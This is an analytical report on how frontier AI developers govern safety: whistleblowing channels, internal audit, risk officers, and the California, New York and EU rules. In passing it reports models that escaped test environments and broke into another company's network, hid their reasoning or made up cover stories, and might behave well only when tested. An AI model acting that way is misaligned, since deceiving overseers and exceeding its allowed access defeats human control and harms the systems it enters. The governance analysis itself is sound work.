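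The federal standard would matter most for warnings about dangers that are serious but not catastrophic. Suppose an OpenAI employee had predicted that a model would escape its test environment and break into another company, as happened to Hugging Face. SB 53 would have required her to argue that the same weakness could lead to over $1 billion in damage or harm to more than 50 people, while Grassley's bill would have required only a reasonable belief that the danger to the public was substantial and specific.

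### The staff who spoke to Axios

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. Some thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

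Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

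With two dozen sources, the report is good evidence of serious worry at both companies. It also suggests that some staff did not trust the internal routes to produce the decision they wanted, since employees take a risk when they talk to a reporter about unreleased models. But it doesn't show that the reporting channels had failed, because Mills does not say whether any of her sources had filed a complaint or what happened if they had. It also can't show how common the worry is, because some sources worked outside the companies and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist.

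The sources also described an open debate inside the companies, so at least some staff could voice their fears to colleagues. If executives heard those fears and disagreed, a better hotline would not have changed the outcome. The employees' complaint would then be about who has the authority to decide. Anthropic's published procedure would not help with that, because a model can be frightening without anyone having breached the policy. Employees could at least file the complaint under OpenAI's separate category for safety concerns, although leadership could still go ahead.

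Marks, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, gave a similar warning under his own name. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, many senior people already know about the danger. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint to Axios that executives are out of touch, unless the worried senior staff are mostly researchers without the power to stop a model.

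### How often people use these channels

Company figures on internal reports would help show whether staff go to journalists after trying internal channels or without trying them. As of December 2025, no frontier AI company regularly published figures on how many reports it received and what came of them. AIWI notes that Anthropic had informally provided some usage information for a review with METR.

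Even a count of reports would be hard to interpret, because a year with none could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. Knowing what share of reports are anonymous would help, since staff who expect fair treatment have less reason to hide their names. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy.

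Older SEC figures give some idea of the risks of reporting internally. AIWI cites data showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their company, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented involved people who did so. The two percentages describe different groups, so comparing them gives only a rough illustration. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. A higher risk for people who report internally is plausible, because an employer can't easily punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about.

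Starting in January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It will not cover complaints that stayed inside the companies, so a low number of reports could mean that internal channels are working, or that worried staff are going to journalists instead.

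## Risk officers and internal audit: the case for independence

A company that relies on its staff to report problems hears about a failure only if someone notices it and is willing to speak up. If Tarn's safety lead approves models without opening the test results, the evaluators may assume that she read their reports, the product teams will be pleased that launches are on time, and nobody will have a reason to complain. Tarn will probably find out only if it employs someone to check, and that person should not work for the safety lead or gain anything from a launch.

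The people who build and ship a model know it best, so their judgement should carry a lot of weight. But even if they are all honest, they should not be the only judges of whether the company followed its rules. They want to release the model, and they are badly placed to find the gaps in their own tests, because a danger they overlooked when designing a test may not occur to them when they review it. If the directors get all their information from these people, the directors will probably miss the same dangers.

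### The Three Lines Model

Many large companies, especially in finance, separate these jobs using the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, reports that most listed companies have adopted it. The first line is the teams that make the product and own its risks. The second line is specialists who help those teams, monitor them and challenge their judgement. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports directly to the board. External auditors and regulators are more independent still because they are outside the company.

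| Line | Who at Tarn | After a model breaks into a test network |
|---|---|---|
| First | Researchers, engineers, product managers and the safety lead who approves releases | The safety lead holds the release while engineers repair a filter |
| Second | The risk officer, the compliance lead and security specialists | The risk officer questions whether the repaired filter is good enough |
| Third | Internal auditors | The auditors check whether Tarn held every release that its rules required it to hold, and tell the board |

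Despite her title, the safety lead is in the first line because she decides whether models are released. Tarn needs her there because she can act within minutes. But she therefore cannot be the one who tells the board how well Tarn controls its releases.

The second line advises and challenges, while the third provides assurance. A second-line security specialist might advise engineers on how to isolate a test network, then challenge them to prove that the isolation works if it looks weak. Assurance is a statement to the board, backed by evidence, that the company's controls work. The specialist could not credibly provide it for this network because she would be vouching for her own advice.

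An executive risk officer is the senior manager in charge of risk management and usually leads the second line. Schuett distinguishes this role from the head of internal audit's. The risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of audit advises it on how far to trust those reports. Tarn's risk officer might report that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. The head of audit might add that the testers had only two days to try, which the directors would want to know before relying on the result.

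### Schuett's argument for internal audit

When Schuett wrote the paper, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. The main benefit of having one would be to find safety practices that do not work. For example, a company's tests of a model can mislead if they miss a dangerous ability or if laboratory results don't predict what happens in the real world. The people who built the model often run the tests themselves. Most tests also record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass.

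Auditors could examine how the company chose its tests, compare them with those of other developers, and question interpretations of the results that suit the company. They could hire outsiders to try to breach the company's security. They could sit in on meetings and interview staff to learn whether people take the safety framework seriously or only meet its formal requirements. Schuett expects some merely formal compliance, because a pause is so expensive.

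OpenAI's incomplete monitoring before the summer of 2026 is an example of what an audit might find. An auditor with little knowledge of AI could have compared a list of the runs in which a model used tools with a list of the monitored runs, and reported the gap to the board. The directors might have accepted the gap, but they would have known about it before the Hugging Face break-in.

Like Caputo, Schuett argues that directors need a source of information other than the executives they oversee, but accepts that it is hard to tell whether auditors would have changed what happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers, although this is not usually part of their job. They are more independent than managers, and because they work for the company, an employee could show them sensitive material without leaking it.

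Schuett concedes three limits:

- **Friction.** Auditors take up the time of senior researchers and can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. If auditors had found flaws in its methods, the board might have ordered new assessments and postponed the release by weeks or months.
- **Capture.** Executives find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Schuett therefore wants external auditors and independent testers as well.
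- **Dependence on individuals.** Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. An auditor who does not understand a test can confirm that staff ran it, but not that the result means anything.

Schuett answers the first of these by arguing that a delay may be in the company's own interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a weak example, because an audit of catastrophic risks would probably not have caught a factual error in a demonstration. A better reply is that most audits review how the company has been working and need not delay any particular launch.

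The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries, where studies have linked it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That link may not be causal, since well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors. The evidence applies best to checks on whether staff followed a written procedure, because that work is similar in a bank and an AI company. It applies less well to judgements about what a model can do, because an undiscovered ability does not leave records the way fraud tends to.

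### How a developer could design its audits

Schuett left open how a developer should set up its auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into four choices.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models; the systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring; governance, such as who approves releases | Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger but cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheaper and last longer but can miss technical failures |
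| Sourcing | An in-house team; an outside firm; an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists | An in-house team knows the company and keeps its secrets inside, but outsiders may distrust its findings. An outside firm looks more independent but needs access to those secrets |
| Frequency | Yearly; every three or six months; one-off reviews after a surprise; continuous automated checks | Frequent audits are more up to date but take staff away from other safety work. Automated checks take less of their time but are expensive to build |
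| Access | Policies and organisation charts; procedures and system documents; interviews and incident records; logs, test results and model weights | Auditors who see more can reach firmer conclusions, but a leak would do more harm |

Auditing only a company's governance can give dangerous false reassurance. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident procedures but did not patch known flaws in its systems, and attackers exploited those flaws in 2017. An auditor who read only the policies could have given Equifax a good report. Such an auditor could also give a good report to an AI company that has an excellent rule for pausing dangerous runs but a kill switch that does not work.

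Annual audits, which are normal in other industries, also look too infrequent for frontier AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. They suggest yearly audits for governance, more frequent ones for whatever changes fastest, and automated checks on systems such as monitoring. They do not recommend auditing everything every quarter, because the same few safety staff would have to answer the auditors' questions each time.

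The value of an audit depends mostly on what the auditor can access. An auditor who sees only written procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but needs interviews and incident records to learn whether people use it. Without technical access, an auditor can offer little or no assurance about the model itself. Companies can limit the risk of a leak by restricting that access. OpenAI, for instance, let the AI safety organisation Apollo Research study the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and capped how much it could request.

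Gomez and colleagues find that staffing internal audit with an in-house head and outside specialists gives a developer the most flexibility, because the head can see the most sensitive material and decide how much of it each specialist needs. This seems right, although they judged cost, friction and independence rather than measuring them, and no frontier developer had tested the design.

### A separate board for internal use

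Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, for the period when a developer uses a model only internally.

The board would make the final decision on whether the company may use a model internally, and would decide which employees could use it and for what. It could set the same kind of limits on other AI systems. The team would regularly update the board on test results and on new uses that staff had found for the model. The board could review usage every day, audit access permissions after a near miss, and demand an outside assessment. Its tools might include logs, alerts for unusual activity and automatic lockouts. It would also decide what to tell governments and other outsiders. For the most capable systems, its members might include government officials.

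The proposal would take the decision away from research managers, who have the most to gain from a model that speeds up their work. It would also cover a period that a check just before release would miss. However, the board would not be independent in the way an auditor is, because it would review how models used the permissions it had given them. If it gave a coding model too much freedom in March, it would be judging its own decision in April. The company would still need someone else to check the board's work.

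Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that even an external board's strength depends on its final authority, and that others may be able to overrule or disband it. They cite what happened to OpenAI's board after it dismissed Altman.

### What companies have put in writing

Few developers have published anything like these arrangements. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One researcher scored each group first, and two others reviewed all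 the scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and no other company scored above 25%. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit, although it was unclear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

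OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, but only 50% for challenge to management, because leadership can decide without the group.

Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto over major steps such as pausing development. OpenAI is clearer than companies that refer only to unspecified governance bodies, because it gives the final decision to its leadership. Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether a model may go ahead, so companies have written more about how they make decisions than about who could block them.

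Governance had the widest gap between what most companies do and what the best do. A company that copied the strongest governance provision from each of the others would score 75%, against a median of 20%. The study suggests the gap exists because companies can adopt roles such as risk officer and auditor from older industries, whereas nobody yet has good methods for some of the technical work. If so, most developers could improve their governance without waiting for new research.

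These scores measure documents rather than conduct. A developer with excellent auditors would score 0% for internal audit if its framework never mentioned them. A developer could also score well and then ignore its promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report. Companies also earn credit for having an arrangement, regardless of its quality. Anthropic's scores are based on the May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since replaced. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance.

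The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June. The institute collected public documents, news reports and test results, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. It could not verify what the companies told it. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. Each chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

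No company did better than a C+ overall. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+, while Alibaba Cloud got a D- and the other four failed. These grades have little to do with risk officers or auditors, because three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns legal structure. The experts considered independent oversight in the safety frameworks category, where Anthropic received a B-. They objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and that xAI has no advisory, audit or oversight body. They also found no audit mechanism at Google DeepMind, where it is unclear who could halt a release.

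Both evaluations found that independent oversight is weak, but they are not fully separate. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when assessing safety frameworks, although the institute's own experts did the grading. A mistake in SaferAI's reading of a framework could therefore appear in both evaluations.

### An officer who approves releases and hears complaints

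Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves decisions about models and receives reports of breaches, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belongs to the first line or the second, though it seems to belong to both.

Whether the officer is independent depends on the complaint. If an employee reports that the security team skipped a required check, the officer may have no reason to protect that team. But if she reports that the officer knowingly relied on a broken test to approve a model, the officer cannot judge the matter, and Anthropic lets her take it to a member of the Board.

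Complaints that do not accuse the officer of anything are harder to handle. Suppose an evaluator reports that her team leader left a bad result out of the evidence for a release. The complaint is about the team leader, so it can properly go to the officer. But to uphold it, the officer would have to admit to approving a model on incomplete evidence, perhaps when customers are already using it. The officer is therefore not independent. The evaluator can take the complaint to another executive instead, but she may not realise that she should.

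Anthropic could send any complaint about an approved model to the risk officer for immediate action, and have someone who had no part in the approval investigate it. The officer understands the evidence and can push for the model's withdrawal the same day, whereas an auditor would first have to persuade somebody with that power. This is a good argument for combining the two roles, but it only justifies telling the officer about the complaint quickly, not letting the officer decide whether the complaint was valid.

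### Anthropic's outside reviews

Anthropic brings in outside reviewers, which partly addresses the worry about insiders judging themselves. In the 2025 version of its policy, which Stelling and colleagues graded, the yearly outside review covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes."

For Heron, the hypothetical model whose safeguards two biologists considered too weak, the reviewer could confirm that colleagues had commented on the draft report, that the right people had approved it, and that the Board had received the biologists' objection. If an executive had suppressed the objection, the reviewer might well find out. But if the executives had read it, disagreed and released Heron, Anthropic would pass the review even if the biologists were right. The review might also come months after the release.

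Outside reviewers have assessed the substance of some of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Gomez and colleagues describe an early example from 2025, in which METR reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic provided written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of the assumptions behind its argument. METR then judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. An internal Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety work also reviewed the report.

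METR relied mostly on Anthropic's answers and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence directly. This approach protects secrets and still lets a good reviewer notice when a conclusion does not follow from the evidence offered, but it is much less likely to reveal that an answer is wrong. If Anthropic's staff believed that a monitor covered all internal use of a model when it covered only most of it, METR might have had no way to find out.

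A review of a Risk Report also assesses the company's argument at one point in time. It does not show whether staff kept the safeguards running afterwards, and it may miss a model that Anthropic releases between reports. Outside reviewers need to be free to publish what they find. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies 0% on committing not to interfere with outsiders' findings, though Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

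Internal auditors could do some of this work between the outside reviews, with more access and less risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies, so Anthropic probably has auditors or will soon hire them after its listing in November. But Schuett notes that auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. Anthropic's may never look at a model unless the directors ask them to. They could usefully start by checking whether every monitor described in the latest Risk Report was running.

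## What the law requires inside the company, and how companies have answered

Most legal duties on frontier developers concern what they publish or report to officials. A few also affect who does what inside the company, and these differ considerably between California, the European Union and New York. For example, the EU's rules come close to obliging Anthropic's directors to have auditors examine its models, while California's law does not oblige them to do so.

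### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and places its main duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained with fewer operations falls outside the law, however capable it is. California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to change the definition.

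A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. Several concern the company's organisation. The company must describe how it reviews test results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company, how it responds to serious incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure staff do all this.

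The law lets each company decide who must approve a release, and a framework in which the chief executive decides everything alone would probably satisfy it. Once a company publishes its framework, though, it must follow it. Suppose Tarn's framework requires the safety lead's approval for every release, and the head of product overrules her. Tarn has broken state law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework had promised only that leadership would consider safety before each release, the same decision would have been legal.

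SB 53 can therefore give a safety decision right legal force, but only if the company chooses to write one down, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check them. According to the paper, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be.

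According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the law would have required outside auditors to check every year, starting in 2030, whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The final law only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors.

A company must review its framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute does not define this term. Tarn would surely have to publish a change that replaced the safety lead's veto with a right to be consulted. It might argue that it does not have to publish a change in who she reports to, although her new manager could make the veto much harder to use.

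Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law, are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. Because they cover internal use, officials can learn about a dangerous model before any customer has seen it, but they depend on the company to assess it properly.

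### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply, and a company may show by other means that it meets the Act. The part of the Code for the most advanced models, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much more specific than SB 53 about who should do what. A company that signs it must allocate four responsibilities, and the Code presumes that a large company has done this properly if it uses the following arrangement:

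- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research. They assign parts of it to the managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
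- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit team or an equivalent behind them and outside auditors where appropriate.

This arrangement is close to the Three Lines Model with a board committee on top. A company may choose a different one, but it then loses the presumption and has to persuade officials that its own is suitable.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could fill the monitoring role only if the officer did not also run research or product development. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require that separation. Companies whose frameworks had nothing on internal audit when Stelling and colleagues graded them would need to make a bigger change to provide assurance.

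Directors and senior executives must also check whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team without a budget for computing power, for example, could not run monitoring like OpenAI's.

Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture." The Code gives examples of signs of one, such as leaders explaining the framework to staff, employees being free to challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys finding that people are comfortable raising concerns. Because these are only examples, a company does not have to run the survey, but it would help directors learn whether staff trust the internal reporting channels.

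The Code also allows a signatory to develop, sell or use a model only if the signatory has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess it again. This resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic has dropped. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether a model meets them.

A signatory must explain that judgement to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. The report accompanying a new model must describe how the company decided to proceed and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. If OpenAI offers Astra in Europe, officials there should have an account of the decision, even though the public does not.

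The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement, which can include demands for information, access to models and recalls, could not begin until 2 August 2026. The Commission has had these powers for four months, so there has been little time for a case to show how strictly it will interpret words such as "suitable" and "appropriate". The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that the Commission would need many more technical staff, and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

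### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment finalizing it on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendment brought the act closer to SB 53. The act now has the same revenue and computing power thresholds as SB 53 and requires a framework on the same ten subjects.

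The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, whereas California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. The difference could matter because it gives New York's officials a better argument against a vague framework.

They will also have more say over its contents. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can write further rules. This office must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than the standard three months, while a company in California only has to choose a reasonable schedule and communicate it. Large developers must file a statement every two years that includes three contacts, in order, for official inquiries. This requirement is modest, but OpenAI's badly addressed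 warning to Services Australia shows how much time a poor contact can waste.

New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own framework. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version of the law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Europe's is therefore the only one of the three sets of rules that calls for assurance from someone other than the people managing the risk.

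### Incident deadlines compared

| Rules | Incident | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The company discovers the incident |
| California | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The company discovers the risk |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The company determines that it happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so |
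| New York | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The company discovers the risk |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | The same |

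New York's deadline puts the most pressure on a company's internal escalation path. Suppose an engineer at Tarn learns at 6 p.m. on Friday that a model has probably caused a critical safety incident. If her knowledge counts as the company's, Tarn must report it by 6 p.m. on Monday, and will miss the deadline if its compliance lead first hears about it at Tuesday's weekly meeting. Tarn needs a rule that gets such news to the person who files the reports within hours of its discovery, including at weekends, and the engineer has to know what counts as a critical safety incident.

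The two states define "critical safety incident" more narrowly than the name suggests. The term covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Neither state's definition clearly covers a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. The European Code lists such theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have five days to report it.

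The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified in California or New York either, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. If OpenAI's model had entered a European agency's portal instead, and the breach had counted as serious under the Code, the five-day deadline would have passed on 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia.

OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish its investigation, but that would also have been a weak justification. A signatory must report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the incident, and must record what it does not yet know. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

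However, all of these reports go to public authorities. A company could meet every deadline without pausing its model or notifying the owner of the system the model had entered. Those steps still depend on the company's own escalation path.

### Proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

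On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". Transformer reports that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

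Evaluators inside a company could help with two weaknesses of today's outside reviews. A resident evaluator might see the tests as staff ran them, instead of relying mostly on the company's answers as METR did at Anthropic. Executives also could not dismiss her or decline to renew her contract. But her usefulness would depend largely on what she could do with a warning. If she had to send it to Washington and wait for an official to use the emergency power, it would have to go through a second escalation path inside the government, which could be as slow as Australia's was.

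The MONITOR Act would work differently because it would require approval from officials. They could veto a release, and the model would stay unreleased if they failed to decide. This would protect against a reckless launch, but an approval requirement tied to release would do little about a model that causes damage during training, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

Anthropic has also tried to influence federal law by circulating a draft bill to lawmakers, which was later leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

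### Two documents at Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. For its legal framework, however, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying. Anthropic said the older policy would stay voluntary and express the company's view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

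OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it put its *Frontier Governance Framework* beside the *Preparedness Framework*.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | Catastrophic risk as the law defines it | Severe harm as OpenAI defines it | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
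| Who looks after it | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Not covered in Anthropic's announcement | The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes | The Legal function runs the update process |
| Who approves changes | The Board, after consulting the Trust | Not covered in Anthropic's announcement | OpenAI's leadership | No approver named; two boards or committees see material changes |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Serves as the framework under SB 53 | Voluntary | Serves as the framework under SB 53 and a public summary for the EU Code |

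The definitions do not match exactly, even where a company follows the statute. California counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that killed 10 people and badly injured 200 would meet its threshold. OpenAI gives more than 50 deaths as its example and does not mention injuries. OpenAI's definition is open-ended and may well cover this attack, but an employee applying the 50-death figure could wrongly exclude it.

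OpenAI's lawyers have more influence over the legal document than over the *Preparedness Framework*. Safety staff, the security chief, the compliance chief, the general counsel and executives may propose changes to it, but the Legal function oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of the Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI has not said whether either body can reject a change.

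SB 53 penalises a company for failing to follow the framework it publishes under that law. If Anthropic breached its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would not automatically violate SB 53 unless its Frontier Compliance Framework contained the same promise. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The state might therefore be able to act if Anthropic falsely announced that its Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a model, even though the approval procedure was voluntary.

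A company can also drop a promise openly. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would prevent companies from abandoning their transparency commitments "quietly". Two months later, it removed language implying that it would pause development, and published the change. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the language had been in a framework required by law, as long as the company published a justification within 30 days.

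OpenAI separates the two documents less clearly, because its legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for "additional detail" on how it governs releases. California could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework, so a release that breached the appendix would violate the law. OpenAI could reply that it was only pointing to background information.

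The same uncertainty affects the *Preparedness Framework*'s rule on halting development of a Critical model. The legal framework allows approval of continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it has no equivalent instruction to halt. Even if a court found that OpenAI had broken the halting rule with Astra, the company might owe California no penalty.

### One process or two

A company can address both the European Code and SB 53 in one document, as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows. The example is written for an imaginary developer and includes a key showing which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. METR does not believe that its example reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could copy it faithfully and still be unsafe.

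The Code requires quick tests at set points during a model's development. METR's imaginary developer runs them whenever its effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. An engineer could build these checks into the software that starts a training run, making the legal duty part of ordinary work. OpenAI is vaguer in its public framework, where it says it "may from time to time" run such tests, for instance when it releases an updated model. The Code requires OpenAI to give the AI Office a full version, which may be more exact.

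Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each had a safety framework before SB 53 took effect. It is less clear whether they have adapted those frameworks to the new laws or written additional ones. The number of documents would be weak evidence of how these companies make decisions, because a company could describe one process in two documents or cover two teams' separate procedures in one.

If OpenAI's legal and compliance staff disappeared overnight, the Safety Advisory Group would still judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, leadership would still decide whether to release it, and an alarm during training would still reach the safety, security and research teams. But the remaining staff might not notice that a European deadline was about to pass or that the governance framework needed an update. On paper, then, OpenAI makes safety decisions as part of its operations and leaves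 much of the reporting to legal and compliance staff.

The contents of OpenAI's two frameworks are also strong evidence that both describe the same process. The legal document's highest tier for cyberattacks describes almost the same abilities as the Critical level OpenAI applied to Astra, and its middle tier for biology closely matches the High level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises under both documents.

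Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, is an exception. The European Code requires companies to assess this risk. OpenAI has included it in the legal framework, but calls its approach "exploratory" and defines no tiers in the public version. OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand, which may be right. But for now, a safety lead deciding whether to hold a release would get much less guidance on manipulation than on hacking.

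Anthropic's arrangement is harder to judge. If its compliance staff disappeared, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still approve Risk Reports under the voluntary policy. But that policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, while the Frontier Compliance Framework evaluates the risk of them in tiers. The law has added a safety check to Anthropic's operations if the people approving a release use those tiers, but only paperwork if a compliance officer fills them in after the decision.

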